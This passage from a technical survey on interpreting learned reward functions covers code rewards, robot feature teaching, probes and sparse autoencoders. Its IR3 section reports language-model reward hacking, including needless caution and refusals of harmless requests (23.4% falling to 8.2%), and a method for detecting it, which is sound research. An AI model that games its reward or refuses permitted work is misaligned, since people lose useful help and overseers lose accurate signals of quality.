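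One helper function searches the screen for text such as "5 minutes 0 seconds" and always sets the hours to zero. If the app ever displayed "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the program would read it as five minutes and give the full reward of 100 to a policy that had been asked to set five minutes. The program also converts an instruction to set 90 minutes into a target of one hour and 30 minutes, so a policy that typed 90 minutes would get no credit for its digits. Whether either flaw matters depends on the app and the instructions, but anyone can check by running the function on a saved screen.

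The Hopper program is much shorter, at under 40 lines, but harder to understand. Its inputs are called "feature 0", "feature 1" and so on, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to learn what the program rewards. Some of the language model's comments on the code are also wrong. It labelled two lines as a "bonus" for negative values of features 0 and 1, because those features were usually negative in expert states, but the code subtracts reward for negative values. The relevant lines add up to −1.0 when feature 0 is −0.4, −0.8 when it is +0.4, and zero when it is zero. The reward therefore favours values near zero, but someone who read only the comments would think it favours negative ones.

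A third printed example is a BabyAI reward for reaching an object. One version gave the full reward of 100 whenever no matching object was visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version gave zero instead. The original rule can be read in two lines of code, whereas Michaud and colleagues needed edited images to discover that their network had learned nearly the same rule.

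A reward written as readable code can still be wrong if the demonstrations don't determine the right rule. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE often ignored the order in which the two doors had to be opened. In the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. They say that one suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone must first notice the missing condition, which is harder to spot than a wrong one.

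### Length and names

Whether a program is too long to check depends on more than its number of lines. When GRACE learned one reward for many BabyAI tasks, the language model wrote few new helper functions after the tenth round and mostly reused existing ones. A reviewer needs to check a shared function only once, although a mistake in it affects every task that uses it.

A search can also favour short programs directly. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, use a language model to write small programs that detect events such as "ball rolls over obstacle" in simulations of moving objects. They then build reward programs from these events, using goals that people state in words instead of demonstrations. The search scores each detector as follows:

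score = agreement + novelty − length penalty − running-time penalty

Agreement is high if similar simulations produce similar patterns of detected events, and novelty is high if the detector differs from those already in the library. The score does not measure whether the detector matches its label. A detector labelled "bounce" could score well by responding to some other event that distinguishes the simulations, so a person would still need to watch some examples to check the label.

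Memery and Subr also found that performance improved when they combined several detectors for each label in a weighted sum. The reader then has several programs to check for each label.

### Rewards that depend on order

A reward that depends only on the current state cannot enforce an instruction such as "open the red door, then the blue one", because once both doors are open, the state looks the same whichever was opened first. GRACE's programs can enforce the order by storing information between steps, but a reader then has to keep track of the stored variables.

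Other representations make the order explicit. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "the blue door stays closed until the red door is open, and eventually both are open". A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task. The machine for the doors starts in the stage "waiting for red", moves to "waiting for blue" when the red door opens, and gives a reward of 1 when the blue door opens after that. Opening the blue door first earns nothing. Memery and Subr cite a 2018 study by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues as an example of recovering specifications with temporal structure. For reward machines, they cite work by Toro Icarte and colleagues from 2019 and 2022.

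Three stages are easy to check, but a task with many subtasks that can be done in any order may need a separate stage for every combination of finished subtasks. Ten such subtasks would give 1,024 stages. The diagram also doesn't specify how to detect events such as "red door opened", so if the input comes from a camera, something else has to recognise them.

### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

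The person who wants the task done can also supply the concepts in a reward. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. Its reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as height above the table, and none of them involves the laptop. When an owner worried about the laptop pushes the arm aside, an ordinary method would adjust the weights on the known features and learn the wrong reward.

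The method first checks whether the known features can explain the push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the actual push was far larger, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks for help.

The person then gives *feature traces*, movements during which the feature's value steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person guides the arm from above the laptop until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network learns the feature by comparing pairs of states from the trace, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the feature's value in place of the return.

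Each state in a trace should have more of the feature than every state after it, so a trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. Training also pushes the feature towards the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end.

A trace shows how much of the feature is present, but not whether the person likes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classifies traces as a supplement to other feedback. Here, the robot gets the missing information from the original push and uses it to set the new feature's weight. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of the study, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also let a person teach every feature from scratch, then learned the weights from a few demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.

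The result is a weighted sum that a person can read in the same way as the commuter's reward. The researchers rescale the features so that the weights reflect the features' relative importance. Each feature is still a neural network with two layers of 64 units.

### Experts, novices and noisy features

The researchers taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm, including height above the table, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, with a wider margin in front of the person than at the sides. They had an exact formula for each feature, so they could check the network's learned version against it at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. The table and laptop features needed only four traces each. For the hardest feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects or between them, the network learned the general shape but not the details.

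They then compared rewards learned from taught features with those learned by a neural network trained by IRL on demonstrations. The true rewards were known combinations of the features.

| Who taught the features | One feature missing from the robot's list | Whole reward built from taught features |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Closer to the true reward than the IRL network | Closer overall, with the clearest gains when the reward combined two or three features |
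| Study participants | Closer to the true reward than the IRL network | No reliable advantage |

Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants, who had technical backgrounds, taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to the researchers' features than to those of an untrained network. One imperfect feature among good ones still helped, but when all the features were imperfect, their errors combined. Bobu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the failure, since the IRL network had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the real robot. The participants also taught features the researchers had chosen, which is easier than working out what they themselves object to in a robot's behaviour.

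### Is it really closeness to the laptop?

Suppose every trace starts above the laptop and moves towards the owner's chair. Closeness to the laptop and distance from the chair both decrease along the trace, so the network may learn either. The feature is called "laptop" in both cases, because the name comes from what the person meant to teach. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers started their traces at several heights and moved outwards in several directions. They also taught one version of the feature with the laptop in various places and tested it with the laptop somewhere new, because a network trained on only one arrangement could learn to avoid a fixed spot on the table.

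In practice, networks trained on the robot's full state often relied on spurious correlations. That state can include 97 numbers, many of them redundant, since the position of one joint largely determines the position of the next. Even with 36 numbers, Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to learn from positions and orientations together, so they gave the network only one of the two, and a heuristic automatically chose which one for each feature. The robot received the locations of the objects rather than images, and extending the method to images remains future work.

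A taught feature is easier to check than a whole reward, because the teacher knows what it should look like. The participants saw a three-dimensional picture of each feature's value around the robot, and most thought the robot had learned the feature correctly. Those who taught all three features better than average were also more confident before they saw the pictures. This suggests that some people can tell when they have taught badly, though the sample was only 12 people. Such pictures work for a feature that depends on the position of the robot's hand, but "comfort", the researchers' example of a feature too abstract to teach easily, would be harder to draw.

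Features can also be learned from comparisons between trajectories. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), adding a learned feature to a hand-coded list improved predictions of people's choices by 2% to 21% for all but one participant, whose choices the hand-coded list already predicted best. Such a feature has no name because nobody set out to teach a particular concept, so a person has to interpret it afterwards.

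### Distance to a learned point

A reward can also be compact because its formula is simple. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a list of hand-defined features and learn a single point θ, which has one coordinate per feature. The reward falls with distance from that point:

R(s) = −½ × (distance from φ(s) to θ)²

With ordinary straight-line distance, each coordinate of θ is an ideal value for one feature, and each feature contributes separately to the penalty. The researchers' preferred version measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that has more room far from the centre than flat space does:

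distance = arcosh(√(1 + |φ|²) × √(1 + |θ|²) − φ · θ)

This makes the features interact. If there are two features and the learned point is zero for both, a state one unit away on either feature alone has a reward of −0.39, but a state one unit away on both has a reward of −0.66 rather than the sum, −0.78. The penalty for moving away on one feature depends on the value of the other, so no single weight describes it.

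Rusu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations in simulated grids where the true reward was known. States near objects of two particular colours were good, but states near only the first colour were bad. A weighted sum of distances cannot express this rule. In the main comparison, on grids with 50 objects, the most strongly curved version they tried led to better policies than the straight-line version, a weighted sum or a neural network.

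They also applied it to the recorded paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, where the true reward was unknown. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's position in the room. The curved reward has 15 learned numbers, compared with 1,601 in the neural network. Its simulated visitors also stayed closer to the real paths, though only four paths were held back for testing.

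Reading the fifteen numbers one at a time misses the interactions between exhibits, even though the list is short enough to print. So the researchers calculated how strongly each of the 78 pairs of exhibits interacted in the learned reward. All eight of the strongest pairs involved exhibit 3 or exhibit 12. To check that this reflected visitors' behavior and not just the formula, they measured how much visitors who came close to one exhibit in a pair also tended to come close to the other. This measure's correlation with the learned interactions was 0.52 for the curved reward, 0.21 for the neural network and close to zero for the weighted sum.

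This supports the researchers' reading, but they had also trained the reward on most of the 26 paths, so the correlation does not show that the interactions would hold for new visitors. The 78 interactions also come from the same 15 numbers and a curvature the researchers set, so the model cannot strengthen the link between one pair of exhibits without affecting others. This may be part of why exhibits 3 and 12 appear in all the strongest pairs.

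## Can the internal features of a reward network be read?

Features that a person teaches to a robot are named before the network learns them, but a reward network trained end to end also forms features that nobody has named. These unnamed features exist only in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Saliency maps relate the reward to the input without examining the activations. A *probe* tests whether the activations contain a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activations into many candidate features, which the researcher then has to name.

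### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. Suppose the commuter's reward now comes from a network that sees camera frames, and a researcher wonders whether it registers rain. The researcher records the activations h for many frames, labels each frame wet or dry, and fits a direction w and a constant b:

P(rain) = σ(w · h + b)

As in the soft trees, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new frames correctly, the activations contain information about rain.

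Even if a probe can detect rain from a reward network's activations, the reward may ignore it. Rain changes the brightness of the whole frame, so some trace of it probably reaches the later layers whatever the reward depends on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original network a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that probes can sometimes beat chance even when the labels are noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a considerable risk of finding spurious correlations because activations have so many dimensions.

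### Removing a concept

The remedy in *Amnesic Probing* is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. If w has length one, the removal is:

new h = h − (w · h)w

Suppose the last layer has two units. The first counts near misses and the second roughly tracks rain, and the reward is −5 times the first. A wet frame with one near miss has h = (1, 1) and a reward of −5. If the probe's direction is (0, 1), removing it leaves (1, 0). The reward stays at −5, correctly showing that rain doesn't affect it.

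But near misses are more common in rain, so a probe may predict rain better by using both units. If the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing it leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the reward rises to −0.8. The researcher would conclude that most of the penalty was for rain, even though none of it was.

Removing more directions increases this risk. The original method removes one probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) re-examined this method by using it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model. The repeated removal deleted hundreds of dimensions, which made it hard to tell whether the damage came from losing the concept. Yet after 20 rounds, a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE replaces the repetition with a single formula that makes a much smaller change.

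A network may also rely on a feature even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers removed the correct answer itself from the activations, performance did not drop, presumably because other directions still carried the information. They suggest also running the opposite test, which keeps only the directions the probes found.

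A researcher can also change a concept instead of deleting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes copying the part of one input's activations that lies along the probe's directions into another input's activations. If copying the rain component of a wet frame into a dry one lowers the dry frame's reward, the reward depends on something in that component, though this may be something that accompanies rain rather than rain itself.

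### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. Reading the units one by one doesn't solve this, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are units, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M, with most of the f's equal to zero

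Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and the sum. To keep the sum short, it either penalizes active features or keeps only the k strongest.

The final layer of a reward network is often a weighted sum, R = w · h + b, where w now holds that layer's weights. The sum of features then carries over to the reward:

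R ≈ (w · d₁)f₁ + (w · d₂)f₂ + … + (w · d_M)f_M + constant

When the output layer is linear, each feature in the last hidden layer has one fixed weight, as in a linear reward. Changing one of these features changes the reward by its weight times the size of the change. For a feature in an earlier layer, the researcher has to run the rest of the network to find the effect.

The breakdown is not unique, however. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h = (3, 4), so the reward is 2. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can express h as five units of that feature. Its weight is 0.4, so it contributes 2. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses both directions, which contribute +6 and −4. Both breakdowns are exact, but the first has a single small bonus, while the second has a large bonus mostly cancelled by a large penalty.

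### Recovering a language model's reward

Researchers have mostly combined IRL with this kind of analysis on language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete response is a trajectory. Developers often train a reward network on human preferences and then train the language model to score highly on it. An outsider who sees only the responses can treat them as demonstrations and try to infer the reward.

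In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model on a known reward for avoiding toxic text, then learned a new reward from the model's responses. The new reward is a weighted sum of the original model's activations. They trained it to score the trained model's response above the original model's response to the same prompt, counting an error double when the toxic response scored higher.

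The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the known reward. The paper's abstract, however, gives a maximum of 85%. In a simpler test, where the model completed sentences with a single adjective, the recovered reward had a precision of 75% and a rank correlation of 0.40 with the known one.

The test was easier than a real audit would be. The researchers paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so they had already selected for the distinction the reward was supposed to reveal. The coordinates of their linear reward are a language model's internal activations, so the weights are no easier to read than weights on pixels, although the researchers wrote that every coordinate has a clear meaning to people.

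### IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, avoid selecting responses by type when they infer the reward, and they use a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features in it. They assume that training changed the model in this way:

trained policy = baseline policy × exp(R/β) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the baseline, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the baseline gives a long answer to a question 50% of the time and the trained model does so 80% of the time. Training has multiplied the probability of a long answer by 1.6 and that of a short one by 0.4. The ratio of these factors is 4, so the long answer's reward is higher by β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. If the baseline had already given long answers 80% of the time, the two rewards would be equal. R therefore measures how training changed the model's preferences and omits those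 the baseline already had.

Z is again too large a sum to compute, so Beigi and colleagues give the reward network one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, in random order, and train it to pick out the first:

P(response i came from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) / (sum of exp(R) over all five responses)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with five candidates. Z and the baseline's probabilities cancel out.

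To check the result, the researchers treated five published reward networks as the true rewards and used each to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case, which its own results contradict. The two rewards favored the same response in a pair 84% to 88% of the time. When the researchers trained new policies on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

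The known rewards are networks trained on preferences. High agreement therefore means that IRL copied a reward well, but nobody had a readable version of the original to check the features against.

The method also leaves some weights undetermined. It only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to that prompt doesn't affect the comparison. For example, a feature that detects medical questions could have a large weight without affecting which answer gets the higher reward. Comparing the reward breakdowns of two answers to the same prompt removes this problem, because the constant is the same for both.

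### Naming and testing the features

Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of the recovered reward network to find reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on a learned reward in ways people would not want. They added an extra penalty for errors that would change the reward. On a set of responses already known to be hacked, they flagged any feature whose average contribution to reward was positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

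GPT-4o labelled each flagged feature by summarizing what the 100 passages that activated it most had in common. A reward that favoured long answers had 22 flagged features, with labels such as wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. One that favoured excessive caution had 19, with labels covering refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. The passages all came from hacked responses, so a label might not fit what the feature responds to in ordinary text.

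The table gives the chance that each score ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Type of hacking | Reward that the policy was trained on | Simple rule, such as length | Contribution of flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed test with a separate measure of quality | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

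Counting words gives about three quarters of the improvement over chance for overlong answers. The features add more in the other two cases, where the simple rules barely work.

The researchers also trained the policy further on a reward that subtracts the flagged features' contribution instead of adding it. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the flagged features were together responsible for much of the problem. It is weaker evidence about any single label, because the intervention changed all the features at once. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples to start from, which, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, limits its use against unanticipated hacking.

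*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a text reward model to make its rewards readable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns a reward for each token of a solution, which can show where the reward drops but not which feature lowered it.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study a language model's behavior instead of its internal features. They ask the model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From its choices they infer weights on three named goals: being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The true weights are unknown, but the inferred weights shift as expected when the prompt tells the model to be informative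 or kind. The method returns to hand-defined features, so it cannot discover a fourth goal.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A feature can be mislabeled even if it separates good examples from bad ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's activations for these solutions, not on a reward network's.

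A score from −1 to 1 measured how cleanly the features separated the two groups. It was 0.005 with all the features and 0.79 with only those that best distinguished the groups, but a high score is expected when features are chosen because they separate the same examples.

Nagilla and colleagues then concluded from control tests that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, a simpler explanation than reasoning quality. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were also much longer. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a good solution above a bad one about 70% of the time. A classifier given the words of the solution did so 75% of the time on new examples. These results come from single runs, but the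 controls are easy to run, and researchers could run them before naming a reward feature "sound reasoning".

### Features that miss their own concept

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. This method cannot reveal inputs that should activate the feature but don't. To test for these, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

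Most of the 1,347 features that scored highly on a standard test of interpretability also responded to most of the new passages, but 82 responded to at most half, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Flaws in the new passages did not cause these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

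One known cause of low sensitivity is that a more specific feature responds in place of a general one. A "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature responds instead. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, so adding features to get a finer description makes this problem worse. In a reward network, if a "near miss" feature responded to only half of all near misses, deleting it would leave the penalty in force for the other half.

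### Features in driving networks

The closest work on camera input concerns networks that drive. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies GTRS, a network that uses camera images and other data to score many candidate trajectories, then follows the best one. Separate outputs estimate, for example, whether a trajectory avoids collisions, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights and makes progress. Like a reward network, GTRS scores trajectories, but it learned to predict known driving scores and uses its predictions to choose its own actions. The analysis therefore explains a driving policy, not a reward inferred by IRL.

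Motzkus and Bernhard placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring outputs. They then replaced individual features with their average values and measured how each score changed. In what looks like another case of causal confusion, a feature for a car close ahead affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights.

They also removed three features that strongly influenced several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original network without the autoencoder. The car stayed on the road more often but made less progress. They chose these features for their influence and their correlation with one another, without knowing what the features represented, so an intervention can improve behaviour without helping to explain it.

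Penalties were harder to interpret than bonuses. The traffic-light output gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, so looking at the highest-scoring scenes reveals little. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring scenes instead, and suggest that future networks should score violations directly. The same advice would apply to a learned reward made up mostly of penalties.

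In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on recorded drives. Its inputs were images from one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The planner's sparse features fell into four groups, which identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, though the route was itself an input. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

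A better test was to edit the image. Changing a green light to red strongly affected a few features, and the planner chose to stop instead of driving on. The researchers then manually increased the values of such features without editing the image. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17, so many features that respond to a red light evidently have little to do with stopping for it.

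No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply sparse autoencoders or a similar method to a reward that IRL learned from images. The technique should transfer, since it needs only the network's activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features it finds in image networks as hypotheses that need controlled experiments. For a reward on individual steps, those experiments would have to include training a new policy, because some features might represent only potential shaping.

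## Do explanations help people judge and correct a learned reward?

Explanations of a learned reward, such as heat maps, contrasting trajectories and sparse features, are useful only if people can act on them. A good explanation should let a person predict the reward for a new case, notice when the reward is wrong, and supply data that correct it.

Predicting a learned reward, noticing its errors and repairing it each need a separate test. To measure prediction, researchers can show people new trajectories and compare their guesses with the learned reward. Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human reader and tested only its predictions. To measure whether people notice errors, researchers have to mix flawed rewards with sound ones. Rejecting 80% of the flawed rewards shows that people can tell the two apart if they reject only 5% of the sound ones, but not if they reject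 80% of those too. To measure repair, researchers can retrain the reward on the data people supply and check whether it gets closer to a known true reward.

### Six ways to explain a linear reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes plans for a broad comparison of explanations for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

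| Explanation | Describes | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Features | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | Features | Only some of the features, with their weights |
| Abstraction | Features | A few broader concepts that each combine several features |
| Trajectories | Behaviour | The best and worst trajectories under the reward |
| Policy summary | Behaviour | What the agent does in states where a wrong action costs most |
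| Reward decomposition | Behaviour | How much each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action |

They proposed four measures of understanding:

- Free response: people describe in their own words how the robot decides, and researchers turn the answer into a list of features and comparisons between weights.
- Feature selection: people pick the relevant features from a longer list and assign weights to them.
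- Preference: people choose the best of several trajectories, and the score is the share of correct choices.
- Best demonstration: people show what they think is the best behaviour under the robot's reward.

The score for the first two measures is the number of items on both the person's list and the correct list, divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. For the commuter's reward, the correct list has three items: progress, near misses, and "near misses weigh more than progress". Someone who lists progress, near misses, left turns, and "progress weighs more than near misses" matches two of the five distinct items and scores 0.4.

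The score for a demonstration is:

1 − (best return − person's return) / best return

If someone drives Route A for a return of 5 when Route B would return 8, they score 5/8, or 0.625. The formula only makes sense for positive returns. If the best possible return is −2 and the person's is −4, the score is 2, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect demonstration.

Sanneman and Shah reported experiments with people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They measured mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire completed after a task. Rewards with more features led to a higher workload and poorer understanding. Direct explanations worked well regardless of the number of features, but showing all or nearly all of the reward increased the workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other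 type of explanation except the direct one. When the reward had many features, people also found abstractions less demanding and rated them more highly.

The measures may favour direct explanations, because two of them test whether people know the features and weights, which a direct explanation states. The choice of trajectories and the demonstration are harder tests, since people have to work out what the weights imply for behaviour. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four such measures statistically and found that they captured two separate things: how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and how closely the resulting behaviour matches. Someone can therefore know the weights and still misjudge what the agent will do. None of the four measures tests whether people notice that a reward is wrong, because answers are always scored against the robot's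 own reward.

These results are discouraging for explaining rewards learned from pixels. The explanation that worked most reliably needs named features, and an abstraction needs somebody to supply the concepts. Direct explanations stayed effective as the number of features grew, although Sanneman and Shah had expected explanations based on behaviour to do better than those based on features in complex settings. Explanations based on behaviour are still possible when features have no names, but the experiments do not show how well people would understand such a reward from behaviour alone.

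### Choosing what to leave out

An abstraction saves effort by hiding differences, so somebody has to decide which differences to hide. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automated this decision with a formula from information theory:

maximize I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X is the set of features, Y is the reward, and Z is the group that the person sees in place of the features. I(X; Z) measures complexity as the number of bits that the group carries about the features, and I(Y; Z) is the number of bits it carries about the reward. A larger β gives a simpler explanation.

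Suppose four types of ground are equally common, with rewards of +1 for grass, +1 for gravel, −4 for mud and −5 for water. An explanation that names the exact type takes two bits, while one that names only which of two equal groups the type belongs to takes one. If the groups are grass with gravel and mud with water, a person who predicts each group's average reward has a mean squared error of 0.125. Grouping grass with mud and gravel with water also takes one bit, but the error rises to 7.625.

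Sanneman and colleagues tested such groupings on people in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. More complex explanations were associated with a higher workload in both tasks, and explanations with less error were associated with a better understanding of the features. Less error was also associated with a better understanding of behaviour in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the pictures of the groups were more complicated.

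The averages in this method can also hide rare cases, as the fitted tree did with the dog that had no owner.

### Correcting a reward through its explanations

The method of Mahmud and colleagues is meant to find and repair errors of this kind. In their dog-walking example, at least four rewards fit the recordings. One ignores dogs, one favours stopping for people with dogs, one for people or dogs, and one for any object, including a plastic bag.

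Each check of an explanation at a recorded state, such as a person crossing with two dogs, is called a verification test. The tester's feedback may be an approval, a choice between two explanations, or the correct contribution of each named feature. The algorithm combines this feedback with the original rankings of trajectories:

P(R | rankings, feedback) ∝ P(feedback | R) × P(rankings | R) × P(R)

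For a weighted sum, P(feedback | R) is zero if the reward's explanations conflict with any of the feedback, so the algorithm discards that reward. For a neural network, training instead minimizes the error on the rankings plus a penalty for explanations that disagree with the feedback. The cycle repeats until the reward passes every test.

If the reward is a weighted sum, one correct explanation that includes signs is enough to determine the whole reward, because the contributions are the weights. A choice between two explanations provides less information. Mahmud and colleagues proved that if the explanations are random, each choice eliminates half of the remaining candidate rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99%. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

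Two of the five simulated tasks show how much correct feedback can help. In one, water always covered the same squares during training, so the standard method often learned to penalize the squares instead of the water. Policies trained on its rewards had an average true return of −6.33. Feedback on any of the three types of explanation raised this to 2.00, the best possible. In the other, the coin-collecting task, coins and enemies had fixed colours during training, and a neural network learned the reward. Feedback given by choosing between signed gradients raised the average return from 0 to 29.1, out of a possible 29.3, although the worst run reached only 17.7.

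Average returns can hide dangerous behaviour, so Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often policies avoided risky states. In the dog task, policies resulting from choices between signed gradients had a nearly perfect average return but still encountered risky states 11% of the time.

Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. They assumed that feedback was always accurate and averaged each result over 60 random repetitions, so the tester was evidently a simulation. The experiments measure how much correct feedback helps, but they don't test whether people can give it. A human tester would have to recognize a wrong contribution in a list of numbers, perhaps hundreds of times, without getting tired or misreading a number's sign.

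When the learned reward is a neural network, training it on feedback about its explanations also makes later explanations less trustworthy as evidence. The network is trained to produce explanations that people approve in the tested states, and a flexible network can do that while its reward stays wrong in other states. Checking explanations in states not used for feedback would help catch such errors.

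### Pointing people to a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about features that people may have neglected, such as the distance to a laptop, use a version of the maximum-entropy formula that gives each feature its own attention level:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating, and φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total along the trajectory. The demonstrations depend on θᵢ and βᵢ only through their product. If that product is zero for the laptop, the weight may be zero, or the person may have paid no attention to the laptop, in which case the weight could be anything.

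After the robot names the feature and receives new demonstrations, the algorithm gives each set of demonstrations its own attention levels. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else in the first set, and did the reverse in the new one. It then fits a single set of weights to both. Standard IRL would pool all the demonstrations and treat the early inattention to the laptop as evidence that the person didn't care about it.

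Merker and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm carrying a cup, with four named features and known true weights. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more about the features the robot named. When one feature was neglected, asking about the features the robot named recovered the reward better than asking about random features in all four cases. When that feature was height above the table, the learned reward performed well from the start, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also stayed low. The robot can therefore ask about a gap that has little effect on behaviour.

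They then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. The participants knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid electronics, and avoid people. The robot requested demonstrations from each person in three ways. The table shows, on a normalized scale, how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

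| How the robot asked | Change in true reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| By first showing how it would move | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| By naming the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward on average, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant. The three approaches did not differ significantly in workload or preference.

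The gain came largely from the separate attention levels. Without them, demonstrations given after people heard the feature's name changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other two approaches. When all three approaches used the correct attention levels, the differences were no longer significant, although naming the feature still tended to do best. In practice, the robot would have to name the feature to justify using those levels, because otherwise it would not know what the person had attended to. The study is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to know what a demonstration is about than that the explanation made people demonstrate much better.

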